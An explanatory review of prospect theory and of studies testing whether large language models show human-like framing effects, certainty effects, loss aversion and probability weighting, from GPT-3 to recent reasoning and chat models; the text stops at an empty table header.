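# Framing, loss aversion and risky choice in large language models

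## Prospect theory and the first test on GPT-3

Prospect theory describes how people choose between options with uncertain outcomes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979, after asking students and university staff to choose between pairs of simple gambles for money. The answers departed in regular ways from the predictions of economists' standard theory of rational choice. Prospect theory later shaped research on investment, insurance and public policy, and Kahneman received the Nobel prize in economics in 2002.

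Since 2022, researchers have put the same gambles to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn by predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of human writing, so they might reproduce human habits of choice. They might instead just do the arithmetic, however the gamble is worded. The difference matters to anyone who asks a chatbot about an investment or a medical treatment, because there is nearly always more than one way to describe the same facts.

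### Expected value and what people do instead

A prospect is a gamble described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. The simplest way to compare two prospects is by expected value, which is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. An 80% chance of $4,000 has an expected value of 0.8 × $4,000 = $3,200. Someone who cared only about the average result over many plays would choose it over a guaranteed $3,000, but most people choose the $3,000.

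That choice proves little by itself. Economists had long assumed that each extra dollar is worth a bit less than the one before, which can make the safe $3,000 the sensible pick. Kahneman and Tversky based their case on pairs of problems where no fixed scale of dollar values could explain both typical answers. For example, dividing both chances in the choice above by four gives a 20% chance of $4,000 against a 25% chance of $3,000. Because both chances shrink by the same factor, anyone who preferred the $3,000 before should still prefer it. In the 1979 experiment, most people switched to the $4,000. Kahneman and Tversky called the extra preference for a guaranteed outcome the certainty effect.

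Preferences also reverse when gains become losses, a pattern called the reflection effect. Most people choose an 80% chance of losing $4,000 over a sure loss of $3,000, although the gamble has the larger average loss. When the same amounts are gains, most people avoid the risk.

Prospect theory accounts for both patterns by changing the expected-value sum in three places. The first change is to the starting point. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, often what they have now, and pay much less attention to their total wealth. The second change puts each outcome x through a value function:

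v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses.

When α is below 1, the curve flattens as amounts grow, so the step from $100 to $200 matters more than the step from $1,100 to $1,200. This diminishing sensitivity applies on both sides of the reference point. The multiplier λ measures loss aversion. A loss weighs as much as an equal gain when λ = 1 and twice as much when λ = 2.

The third change replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

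w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ = 1, the formula returns the stated probability. When γ is below 1, it inflates small probabilities and shrinks moderate and large ones. The value of a gamble with a single non-zero outcome is w(p) × v(x). For several outcomes of the same sign, the later version of the theory applies the weighting to cumulative probabilities, such as the probability of winning at least a given amount.

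The usual human values for these parameters come from *Advances in Prospect Theory*, in which Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students make long series of choices between a gamble and various sure amounts. The median α was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25. They estimated the probability-weighting parameter γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The raw answers also show loss aversion. To accept a gamble with an even chance of losing $100, the median student wanted the other outcome to be a gain of $202.

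A γ of 0.61 is a large distortion. A 1% chance gets a weight of about 5.5%, a 50% chance about 42%, and a 99% chance about 91%. Going from 99% to certainty therefore adds about 9 percentage points of weight, which produces the certainty effect. With the 1992 estimates, the sure $3,000 in the example above scores 1,148 and the gamble 898. When both chances are cut to a quarter of their original values, the $4,000 option scores 386 and the $3,000 option 334, so the preference flips as it did in the experiment.

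These patterns have held up well in people. For *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Kai Ruggeri and colleagues gave 17 of the original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Twelve of the 13 comparisons between problems came out as they had in 1979, but most of the effects were smaller. For example, participants now split almost exactly in half between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000.

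Not everyone behaves as prospect theory describes. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that about a quarter of participants in framing studies show no effect of wording. The theory has no account of how much people will vary, and taken literally it predicts that everyone facing the same choice will answer the same way. This is a problem when the subject of the experiment is a language model, whose answer comes as a probability.

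### Putting a gamble to a language model

The researcher gives the model a short text containing a question about which option the reader prefers and two gambles, labelled F and J. The text ends with the word "Option", so the natural next word is one of the two letters. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the researcher reads off the probability of F, written p(F). A p(F) of 0.5 means that the model favours neither option.

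A single p(F) is hard to interpret, because a model may favour a letter or a position in the list for reasons unrelated to money. Researchers therefore vary the order of the options and compare two problems that differ only in the feature under study. They measure the difference with the log-odds ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, p(F) / (1 − p(F)), in one problem minus the natural logarithm of the odds in the other. Zero means that the feature made no difference. By convention, a positive number means that the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's answers do.

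Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, applied this method to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on hundreds of billions of words. Their preprint, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022), appeared in June 2022. The journal PNAS published the revised article under the same title in February 2023 (Binz and Schulz, 2023).

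Binz and Schulz first checked whether GPT-3 could choose sensibly between gambles. At the time, OpenAI offered the model in four sizes, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. Binz and Schulz gave them more than 13,000 gambles from an existing collection for which human answers were available. They scored each choice by its regret, meaning the expected value of the better option minus that of the option chosen. The three smaller models did no better than chance, while Davinci did clearly better than chance but clearly worse than people.

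The only model worth testing for biases still gave up more expected value than ordinary human participants did. A departure from expected value can be a human-like bias, but it can also be a failure to work out which gamble is better, and GPT-3 was evidently prone to such failures.

### Three biases out of six

For the bias test Binz and Schulz gave Davinci 17 of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, arranged in 13 pairs that cover six biases. They reported three of the six. GPT-3 showed a framing effect, a certainty effect, and an overweighting bias, which is a tendency to treat a difference between two small probabilities as more important than the same difference between two large ones. It did not show the other three:

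- the reflection effect (which the PNAS article defines the wrong way round, with people seeking risk among gains);
- the isolation effect, a change of preference when the same gamble is broken into stages;
- magnitude perception, their name for diminishing sensitivity to amounts.

The framing pair shows how the scoring works. In one version, the model reads that it has received $1,000 and must choose between a 50% chance of gaining another $1,000 (option F) and a sure gain of $500 (option J). In the other, it reads that it has received $2,000 and must choose between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 (F) and a sure loss of $500 (J). In both versions, J leaves $1,500, and F leaves either $1,000 or $2,000 with equal chances. A chooser who considered only final wealth would therefore pick the same option both times.

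Prospect theory predicts that people will take a sure $500 over a half chance of gaining $1,000, but will risk a half chance of losing $1,000 to avoid a sure loss of $500. Most people do choose this way in both cases. On the 1992 estimates, the risky gain is worth only 77% as much as the sure gain, and the risky loss hurts only 84% as much as the sure loss. GPT-3's probability for option F was 0.515 in the gain version and 0.617 in the loss version. The odds on F rose from 1.06 to 1.61, a log-odds ratio of 0.41.

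GPT-3's choices shifted in the same direction as people's, but showed only half of the human pattern. People avoid the gamble in the gain version, while GPT-3 was close to indifferent. It leaned towards the gamble when the options were worded as losses.

The preprint's appendix lists p(F) for all 17 problems, and the results for individual pairs are much less clear-cut than a count of three out of six. The log-odds ratios below are calculated from those probabilities.

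| Bias | What changes between the two problems | p(F), first problem | p(F), second problem | Log-odds ratio (positive = human direction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Gains become losses, same final wealth | 0.52 | 0.62 | +0.41 |
| Certainty | A sure $2,400 becomes a 34% chance | 0.20 | 0.39 | +0.89 |
| Certainty | A sure $3,000 becomes a 25% chance | 0.28 | 0.22 | −0.30 |
| Certainty, losses | A sure loss of $3,000 becomes a 25% chance | 0.69 | 0.38 | +1.30 |
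| Overweighting | Chances of 45% and 90% become 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.06 | 0.49 | +2.73 |
| Overweighting, losses | The same change, among losses | 0.50 | 0.35 | +0.62 |
| Reflection | $4,000 at 80% or $3,000 for sure: gains become losses | 0.28 | 0.69 | +1.75 |
| Reflection | $4,000 at 20% or $3,000 at 25%: gains become losses | 0.22 | 0.38 | −0.74 |
| Reflection | $6,000 at 45% or $3,000 at 90%: gains become losses | 0.06 | 0.50 | +2.75 |
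| Reflection | $6,000 at 0.1% or $3,000 at 0.2%: gains become losses | 0.49 | 0.35 | +0.60 |
| Reflection | $5,000 at 0.1% or $5 for sure: gains become losses | 0.10 | 0.83 | −3.81 |
| Isolation | $4,000 at 20% or $3,000 at 25%: one step becomes two | 0.22 | 0.67 | −1.94 |

The certainty effect appears in the first gain pair, where F offers a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and J offers a sure $2,400. When the 66% chance of $2,400 is removed from both options, p(F) nearly doubles, as the theory predicts, though it stays below one half. The effect is absent in the other gain pair, the $3,000 and $4,000 problem from the start of this section. Removing the sure option should make F more likely, and most people in the 1979 experiment did switch to F, but GPT-3's p(F) fell from 0.28 to 0.22. Because the effect is clear in only one of the two gain pairs,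 the evidence for a general preference for certainty is weak, even counting the loss pair in its favour.

The results behind the verdict of "no reflection effect" are similarly mixed. Three of the five pairs moved in the human direction, one of them by a lot, and the other two moved in the opposite direction.

The largest of the contrary results, the $5,000 pair, also casts doubt on the overweighting finding. People tend to prefer a one-in-a-thousand chance of $5,000 to a sure $5, much as they buy lottery tickets, and to pay $5 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5,000, much as they buy insurance. The two options in each problem have the same expected value, and prospect theory explains both preferences by the overweighting of small probabilities. GPT-3 showed the opposite preferences, with a p(F) of 0.10 for the lottery and 0.83 for going without the insurance. A model that consistently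 overweighted small probabilities would not choose this way, regardless of its choices in the pairs that Binz and Schulz counted under overweighting.

In the isolation problem, the model reads about a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. If the game goes on, the choice is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000. People tend to ignore the first stage and take the sure money. GPT-3 chose the gamble with a probability of 0.67, compared with 0.28 when the same two options stood alone. The first stage therefore affected its choice, but it did not reason through that stage correctly, because multiplying out the stages gives exactly the 20% and 25% problem, where its p(F) was 0.22.

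One test of diminishing sensitivity offers a choice between a 25% chance of $6,000 and a gamble that splits the prize into a 25% chance of $4,000 and another 25% chance of $2,000. Prospect theory predicts that people will prefer the split gamble when the amounts are gains and the single large amount when they are losses. GPT-3 preferred the split gamble both times, with a p(F) of 0.21 for gains and 0.20 for losses. However, the loss prompt printed in the preprint omits the word "losing" before the $2,000, so that part of the gamble reads like a gain. This error alone may explain why GPT-3's preference barely changed.

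### How much weight the result can bear

The bias findings come from one model and one prompt format. Binz and Schulz tried twelve variants of the prompt, changing the instruction, the currency and the labels of the options, and with ten of them GPT-3 chose better than chance but worse than people. However, they ran the variants on 2,500 of the ordinary gambles, scored only the quality of the choices, and did not repeat the 17 bias problems. The shift from 0.515 to 0.617 is small enough that a different wording might enlarge it or eliminate it.

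The GPT-3 test also doesn't measure loss aversion, perhaps the best-known part of the theory. Measuring it requires a mixed gamble, with both a possible gain and a possible loss, like the even chance of losing $100 or winning $202 in the 1992 experiment. Apart from the slip in the split-prize prompt, all 17 problems offer either gains alone or losses alone. When both options are losses, λ multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the theory's formula predicts the same answers whether GPT-3's λ is 1 or 5. The framing result doesn't measure λ either, because its loss version also offers only losses. Later experiments estimated λ for language models.

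Besides the gambles, Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 twelve famous short puzzles from psychology, and every answer was either correct or a mistake that people commonly make. They warned against reading much into this, because the puzzles, or close variants, were probably in its training text. GPT-3's answers to slightly altered puzzles supported the warning. In one puzzle, 85% of a town's cabs are green and 15% are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies the cab in an accident as blue. Asked for the probability that the cab was blue, GPT-3 answered 0.4, which is about right and better than most people manage. Asked for the probability that it was black, GPT-3 answered 0.2, the same as the witness's error rate, although the town has no black cabs.

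In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, a reply in the same journal, Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023) repeated the warning about human-made content in the training data. Binz and Schulz's answer to the problem was to rely on tasks that a program generates afresh, which no model can have read beforehand. This answer works much better for the 13,000 gambles than for the 17 bias problems, which reuse the amounts and probabilities of the 1979 article. That article is one of the most cited papers in economics, and textbooks have reprinted its text and typical answers for decades.

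## Does wording a choice as a gain or a loss change the answer?

The framing problem that Binz and Schulz put to GPT-3 was about money. A more famous one, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, is about lives. An outbreak threatens to kill 600 people, and the reader must choose between two programmes:

- In the gain version, the first programme saves 200 people. The second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.
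- In the loss version, 400 people die under the first programme. Under the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die.

Both versions appear to describe the same two programmes. The sure programme leaves 200 survivors, and the risky one leaves either 600 or none, with an average of 200. Yet in the 1981 study, 72% of participants who read the gain version chose the sure programme, compared with 22% of those who read the loss version.

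A framing effect is a change in choice when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. Its size is the share of people who choose the sure option under gain wording minus the share who choose it under loss wording. The difference was 50 percentage points in a 1981 study, and most later results are smaller. Kühberger reports a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies in which 63% chose the sure option under gain wording and 41% under loss wording, a difference of 22 points.

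Prospect theory explains the effect mainly by diminishing sensitivity. On the 1992 estimates, a one-third chance of saving 600 people is worth 88% as much as saving 200 for certain, so the sure programme looks better. A two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is only 81% as bad as 400 certain deaths, so the gamble looks better. The theory therefore predicts that the majority will choose the sure programme when the options are worded as lives saved and the gamble when they are worded as deaths. Wording can also shift choices without reversing the majority, as it did with GPT-3, which leaned towards the gamble in both versions.

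### Are the two wordings equivalent?

The effect counts as a bias only if the two versions describe the same outcomes, and some psychologists doubt that they do. People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which leaves the fate of the other 400 open, and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On those readings the sure programme is better in the gain version than in the loss version, so it is sensible to switch choices. The psychologist David Mandel raised this objection in 2014 and 2015. Payne (2025) writes in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* that Mandel's work showed the classic effect largely disappears once researchers account for how people read the numbers.

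One reply is that the problem fixes the total at 600, so anyone who hears that 200 will be saved can work out that 400 will not. The 1979 money problem gives a better reply, because a sure gain of $500 on top of $1,000 leaves no part of the outcome unstated. Most people still take the sure gain but choose the gamble when the same final amounts are described as losses.

Kühberger also describes a 2001 experiment in which the political scientist James Druckman stated both halves of the sure outcome, that 200 people will be saved and 400 will die. The framing effect disappeared. This result fits the objection, because the full statement removes the ambiguity, but it also fits prospect theory, because a reader who sees a gain and a loss together has no single frame to follow. The dispute is still unresolved for people, and it also affects the tests on language models, because not all of their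 wordings are exact complements.

### Gambles without a story

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 language models with 360 people in the United States. They used three pairs of prospects, close to the classic ones but with new amounts:

- a 33% chance of $100, or a 34% chance of $96;
- an 80% chance of $5,000, or $3,500 for certain;
- a 10% chance of $7, or a 20% chance of $4.

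Each pair appeared once as gains and once as losses. For the models, one question in nine gave the amounts and probabilities of each option. The rest showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, without stating the odds. Ge and colleagues also varied the order of the options and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a short mathematical one. This made 324 questions per model, each asked ten times.

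For every question, the researchers recorded how often a model picked a given option. They then correlated those shares with people's choices and with the choices of an imaginary agent that always picks the option with the higher expected value. A correlation of 1 means the two move together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, which their developers train to work through problems before answering. Their correlations with expected value ranged from 0.86 to 1. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved as conversational models, which developers tune mainly for dialogue, and their correlations were all below 0.5. The correlation for people was 0.14, probably because the pairs resemble problems on which people are known to depart from expected value.

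None of the seven models chose much like people. The closest was Claude Haiku 4.5, with a correlation of 0.42. So although the conversational models often departed from expected value, they did so mostly in different cases from people.

Ge and colleagues also report that whether they saw the gain or loss version made little difference to reasoning models, but affected conversational models more than it affected people. However, the loss version changes the outcomes as well as the wording. It turns a chance of winning $5,000 into a chance of losing $5,000, so it tests the reflection effect. Someone who follows expected value has to switch, choosing an 80% chance of winning $5,000 (worth $4,000 on average) over a sure gain of $3,500, but a sure loss of $3,500 over an 80% chance of losing $5,000.

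A chooser who switches options completely when the amounts change sign gets the maximum consistency score. On the $5,000 pair, that includes someone with the textbook human pattern, who takes the sure gain but gambles on the loss. A low score means that a model tended to keep the same option. Position may partly explain low scores among conversational models, because the order of the options influenced them strongly, and a model that always picked the first option would score zero on both order and framing. The experiment shows that reasoning models do the arithmetic correctly for both gains and losses, but it can't show how any model reacts to a change in wording alone.

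All seven models followed expected value less closely and chose more like people when they saw histories of payoffs instead of probabilities. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. The length of the histories probably did not cause the shift, since many models came closer to expected value with 100 payoffs than with 20. People followed expected value more closely when they saw histories, which accounts for some of the increased resemblance.

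### What separates the two kinds of model

OpenAI doesn't publish enough about how it trained GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 to show why the two differ. Ge and colleagues therefore compared open models, whose weights anyone can download, in pairs of the same family and size. They used one pair each from Qwen2.5 and Olmo 3, with 7 billion parameters, and one from Qwen3, with 30 billion. In each pair, the version trained for mathematics or reasoning grouped with the reasoning models, and the ordinary chat version grouped with the conversational ones. They conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key factor.

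In copies of the Olmo models saved at successive stages of training, the two versions already differ after the first stage, in which a model learns from example answers. But the chat version began that stage from a copy of the reasoning version, so it had already learned from the reasoning examples before it ended up among the conversational models. Reasoning models also usually write out their working before they answer, and comparing the pairs can't separate the effect of the training from that of writing out the working.

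Asking conversational models to explain their answers did not make them choose like reasoning models. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models' choices closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of the improvement. The prompt asked for a letter plus an explanation, so a model could choose a letter before doing any arithmetic.

### The same question inside a story

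Payne, of King's College London, found that reasoning models react to framing about as much as other models. He gave seven short stories to five models, including two reasoning models (OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking mode on). Every story offered a choice between 0.5 points for certain, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points, so all three options had the same expected value. The GPT-3 study had tested prospect theory on a language model three years earlier, although Payne described his experiments as the first such tests.

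Payne scored the safe option 0, the middle option 1 and the riskiest option 2. The framing effect is the average score in the loss version minus the average in the gain version. A positive number, up to a maximum of 2, means more risk-taking in the loss version, as prospect theory predicts.

| Story | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | Range over all five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.64 | +1.68 | +1.40 to +1.84 |
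| Border dispute | +0.27 | +0.56 | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.28 | +0.40 | +0.23 to +0.44 |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.13 | +0.45 | −0.16 to +0.45 |
| Trade route dispute | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.36 to +0.08 |
| Business merger | +0.08 | −0.24 | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Career change | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.60 to −0.37 |

The largest framing effect by far in Payne's study is in a civilian story about sport, and the average over all models is 0.38 for the three civilian stories and 0.22 for the four geopolitical ones. His claim that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones therefore doesn't hold as a general rule. The direction of the effect is more consistent across the military stories, though. All five models took more risk when the choice was worded as a loss in the maritime crisis and in the English border dispute, whereas the effect was reversed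 in every model in the career story.

These are also probably not framing effects in the strict sense, because the two versions of each story describe different situations. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is level with two minutes left, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind. Being that far behind is a good reason to try something desperate, and GPT-4o gave this as its reason when it chose the riskiest play. In the career story, the loss version instead gives a good reason to take the guaranteed job, because it describes a declining industry with widespread layoffs.

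### Why the two experiments disagree

Unlike the bare gambles, Payne's stories have a plot, change the facts between versions, and offer options with equal expected value. The last difference may matter most for a reasoning model. In Ge and colleagues' gambles, one option always had the higher expected value, so a model could choose by calculating it, but that calculation doesn't settle the choice in Payne's stories. o3 calculated the expected values in about 85% of its military decisions. In the answers Payne prints, it noted that they were equal and then chose on other grounds, such as deterrence or the danger of escalation.

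Payne also gave o3 and GPT-4o the choice in mathematical symbols, without any story, and the framing effect disappeared. o3 gave indifference as its answer in all 200 trials and GPT-4o did so in 196 of 200. When Payne made them pick, both took the sure option every time in both versions. This shows that the story matters, but it does not isolate the effect of wording, because removing the story also removed the 15-point deficit and the layoffs. o3's printed working also starts from a value function in which every point counts equally, which makes indifference the only correct answer.

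A cleaner test would keep the facts fixed, change only the wording, and use a question that arithmetic can't settle. A benchmark from October 2026 comes close.

### Advice on real-life decisions

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 scenarios about health, money, education and careers, and legal disputes. In one, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. The gain version mentions a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version mentions a 40% chance that it will not. Each scenario had gain, loss and neutral versions at four probability levels, making 2,880 prompts in total. The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

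The answer differed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 of 6,644 complete groups, or 32.4%. Only 42 groups (0.63%) switched between yes and no. The most common change, in 1,301 groups, was from uncertain under gain wording to no under loss wording. Another 681 went from yes to uncertain. Chance variation explains only a small part of these differences. When Zhang and colleagues repeated identical prompts on a smaller set of scenarios with three of the models, the answers differed 7% of the time, compared with 34% across the two wordings.

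Framing also affected reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which followed expected value closely in the bare gambles, changed its answer in 32.6% of groups, and GPT-5 did so in 33.4%. Qwen3-VL-235B was the least affected model, at 21.6%, while GPT-4o-mini changed its answer in 63.3%. The prompts don't include how much the user stands to gain or lose, so no model could calculate an expected value. This supports the view that reasoning models resist framing mainly when they can calculate the answer. Gemini's rate fell to 14.1%, though, when Zhang and colleagues reworded a sample of the scenarios in more conversational language.

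In the disease problem, loss wording makes people gamble, but here it mostly made the models advise against acting, which in the startup example is the cautious choice. Kühberger classes descriptions such as "70% success" and "30% failure" as attribute framing. The favoured explanation for this kind of framing is that a negative label calls up negative associations. The result is therefore evidence that wording changes advice, but not evidence for prospect theory.

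Zhang and colleagues also tried two remedies. Telling the models to base their advice on the underlying probabilities and disregard the phrasing cut changes in advice from 34.2% to 22.8%. Restating the odds in a standard form, with both the 60% and the 40% in one sentence, cut them to 6.7%, about the rate for identical prompts. This is expected, because the restatement turns the gain and loss versions into the same sentence. It doesn't make the models less sensitive to wording, but a chatbot's developer could still use it to rewrite a user's question before the model sees it. The advice would then be more consistent, though not necessarily good.

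### Does more information help?

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested whether the framing effect weakens when a model can read more before choosing, as people seeking advice and many AI systems often can. They wrote four problems based on the 1981 one, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, and gave each in gain and loss wording. Depending on the condition, a model had no cards or could open up to two, three or four of seven cards with details such as cost, timing and the worst case. The six models, tested in November 2026, made 11,519 choices, all without a reasoning step.

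The table gives the framing gap in percentage points, as defined for the disease problem.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The first column is the best evidence that conversational models react to true rewording in the same direction as people. All six gaps are above the human average of 22 points. The 198 students who took a version of the test showed a gap of 19 points when they opened no cards or one. That figure is only a rough guide, because the students saw each topic in a single wording and always saw the gain problems first.

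With cards, 17 of the 18 gaps were smaller than the same model's gap without them. After the first 360 runs, Chandramouli and Gernand decided to call a gap negligible only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Only two of the 18 gaps met that standard, GPT-4.1's with four cards and Qwen3's with two. More cards did not always shrink the gap, as GPT-4o-mini's grew from 36 points with two cards to 66 with four.

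Even the reductions may have little to do with framing. Most of the cards give reasons against the gamble, so they push a model towards the sure option whatever the wording. The cards also describe outcomes both as saved and as lost, much as Druckman's full statement did. In addition, the prompt without cards had a different format from the others. Chandramouli and Gernand could not separate the effects of these features.

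For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the remaining gap came from the outbreak problem in which 400 people will die for certain. With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the sure programme in 73% of runs of that problem and GPT-4o in 66%, while both chose it in at least 96% of runs of every other problem. The outbreak problem is the closest to the 1981 original, so the models may have been repeating a pattern from their training text. They may also have been responding to the mention of deaths, which the gain version leaves out.

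## Loss aversion and probability weighting

Loss aversion, which λ measures, is easy to confuse with risk aversion, a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same expected value. People can be risk-averse even when they have nothing to lose, because diminishing sensitivity is enough to make someone take a sure $500 over a 50% chance of $1,000. Loss aversion also differs from the framing effect, which can appear even when no choice involves weighing a gain against a loss.

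An even chance of winning some amount G or losing $100 sets a gain against a loss. If both outcomes get the same decision weight and the curvature α is 0.88, the 1992 estimate, the gamble is worth accepting when G^0.88 is larger than λ × 100^0.88, so G must exceed $100 × λ^(1/0.88). Someone with no loss aversion (λ = 1) needs just over $100. The amount needed rises to about $108 at a λ of 1.07, $169 at 1.59, and $251 at the human estimate of 2.25. The formula is only an approximation even for people. The median student in 1992 asked for $202, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.86.

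### Why the gambles must mix gains and losses

Nobody chooses with perfect consistency, so researchers fit a formula for the probability of taking the gamble:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ(V_gamble − V_sure))).

V is the value of each option, and μ measures how consistently the chooser picks the better one. At μ = 0 the chooser is equally likely to pick either option, and at a high μ the chooser nearly always picks the better one.

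When both options are losses, λ multiplies the whole difference between their values, so only the product μ × λ affects the choice. On loss-only questions, someone with a λ of 2 and a μ of 1 will choose exactly like someone with a λ of 1 and a μ of 2, so asking more of these questions cannot distinguish them. In a mixed gamble, λ multiplies the loss but not the gain, which makes it possible to estimate the two parameters separately.

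### Choices with little loss aversion

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave nine chat models choices between a gamble and a sure amount, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. Each model answered 90 questions in each of 30 runs. A third of the questions offered a choice between a sure £0 and an even chance of a gain or a loss, and the rest involved only gains or only losses. In the mixed gambles, the gain ranged from half to three times the loss, capped at £12. That range is wide enough to detect human-level loss aversion for losses below about £5.

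The second column gives λ from the mixed gambles. The third is calculated from each model's fitted λ and curvatures, and the last shows how many of the model's choices on all 90 questions prospect theory predicted correctly.

| Model | λ | Gain needed to risk losing £5 | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | £2.50 | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | £5.60 | 73% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | £5.10 | 95% |
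| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | £5.60 | 92% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | £5.50 | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | £5.30 | 94% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | £5.20 | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | £5.50 | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | £8.70 | 62% |

A person with the 1992 parameters would want about £12.60. All nine values of λ are well below both the 1992 estimate of 2.25 and the average of 1.96 that Marks and Vollberg cite from a 2024 meta-analysis of human studies. The two extreme values are poor evidence of an attitude to losses, because GPT-4o mini took the gamble 54% of the time even when it had the lower expected value, and Llama 4 Maverick seldom took it, whether it was the better option (32%) or the worse one (23%). The other seven models required a possible gain only slightly larger than the possible loss.

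Marks and Vollberg cite studies in which people felt small gains more strongly than small losses, so the human loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 may be too high a benchmark for a £5 gamble.

Prospect theory still described the choices of eight of the nine models better than expected value did. It can do this with a λ near 1 because it has other parameters, and most of the improvement usually came from curvature. For Kimi K2.5, adding curvature to the expected-value formula improved the fit by 703 points on a scale that penalises extra parameters, and adding λ improved it by only another 60. Choices between options with the same expected value also favour the theory. Most models took the sure option in these cases at least 62% of the time, while a chooser who cared only about expected value would be indifferent. A λ slightly above 1 is enough to explain why a model refuses an even chance of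 winning or losing £5.

A second experiment, on stock trades, shows that such a λ can be misleading. In three of its six conditions, the models bought whenever the possible gain exceeded the possible loss and never bought when the two were equal. The fitted λ was 1.106 in all three, but any value slightly above 1 would produce the same choices. Marks and Vollberg therefore don't interpret λ when the fitted formula predicts 98% or more of the choices.

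### Stronger feelings about gains

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how winning or losing each amount would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). People in an earlier version of this task rated gains and losses as about equally intense. When each amount came in a separate prompt, eight of the nine models gave gains more extreme ratings than equal losses. The ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, did so only for amounts above about £2. Gemini 3 Flash gave about +50 for gains of £6 or more and about −26 for losses of the same size.

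The ratings also flattened much faster than the human value function, with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. For Kimi K2.5, raising a win from £1 to £10 lifted the rating only from 18 to 29.

Two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano, also rated all the amounts together in one list. Their curves became almost straight, with exponents of 0.87 to 0.98. GPT-5 nano no longer rated gains as more intense than losses, and Kimi now rated losses as slightly more intense. Comparing the amounts may have helped the models space out their ratings, but the list format may also have led them to copy the amounts. In 25 of its 30 runs, GPT-5 nano repeated the amount as its rating, giving +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it. A third condition kept the separate prompts but showed the model its earlier ratings, and the curves straightened only partly.

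Llama 3.1 405B, a base model trained only to predict text, also tilted towards gains in a preliminary test. Its fitted ratings were +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing £5. Preference training is therefore unlikely to be the only source of the tilt. The training text may be another, since positive emotion words are more common than negative ones in human language. However, the base model saw an earlier prompt that did not state the 50% chance, and its provider withdrew the model before Marks and Vollberg could repeat the test. The test also measured only ratings, so it gives no λ for a base model's choices.

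### Earlier, higher estimates

Two years earlier, *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) had reported much stronger loss aversion. It used a method from fieldwork in Vietnam that estimates three parameters, for curvature, probability weighting and loss aversion (λ). The chooser sees a list of paired gambles in which option B becomes more attractive from row to row, and names the last row where option A still seems better. The answers to two 14-row lists with only gains limit the possible values of the curvature and probability weighting parameters, and the answer to a list of seven gambles that mix gains and losses then limits λ.

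Jia and colleagues gave three models the lists 300 times each. Their formula for probability weighting, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a), differs from the 1992 formula, so a is not the same parameter as γ, but in both formulas, values below 1 inflate small probabilities.

| Chooser | λ | a | Weight of a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
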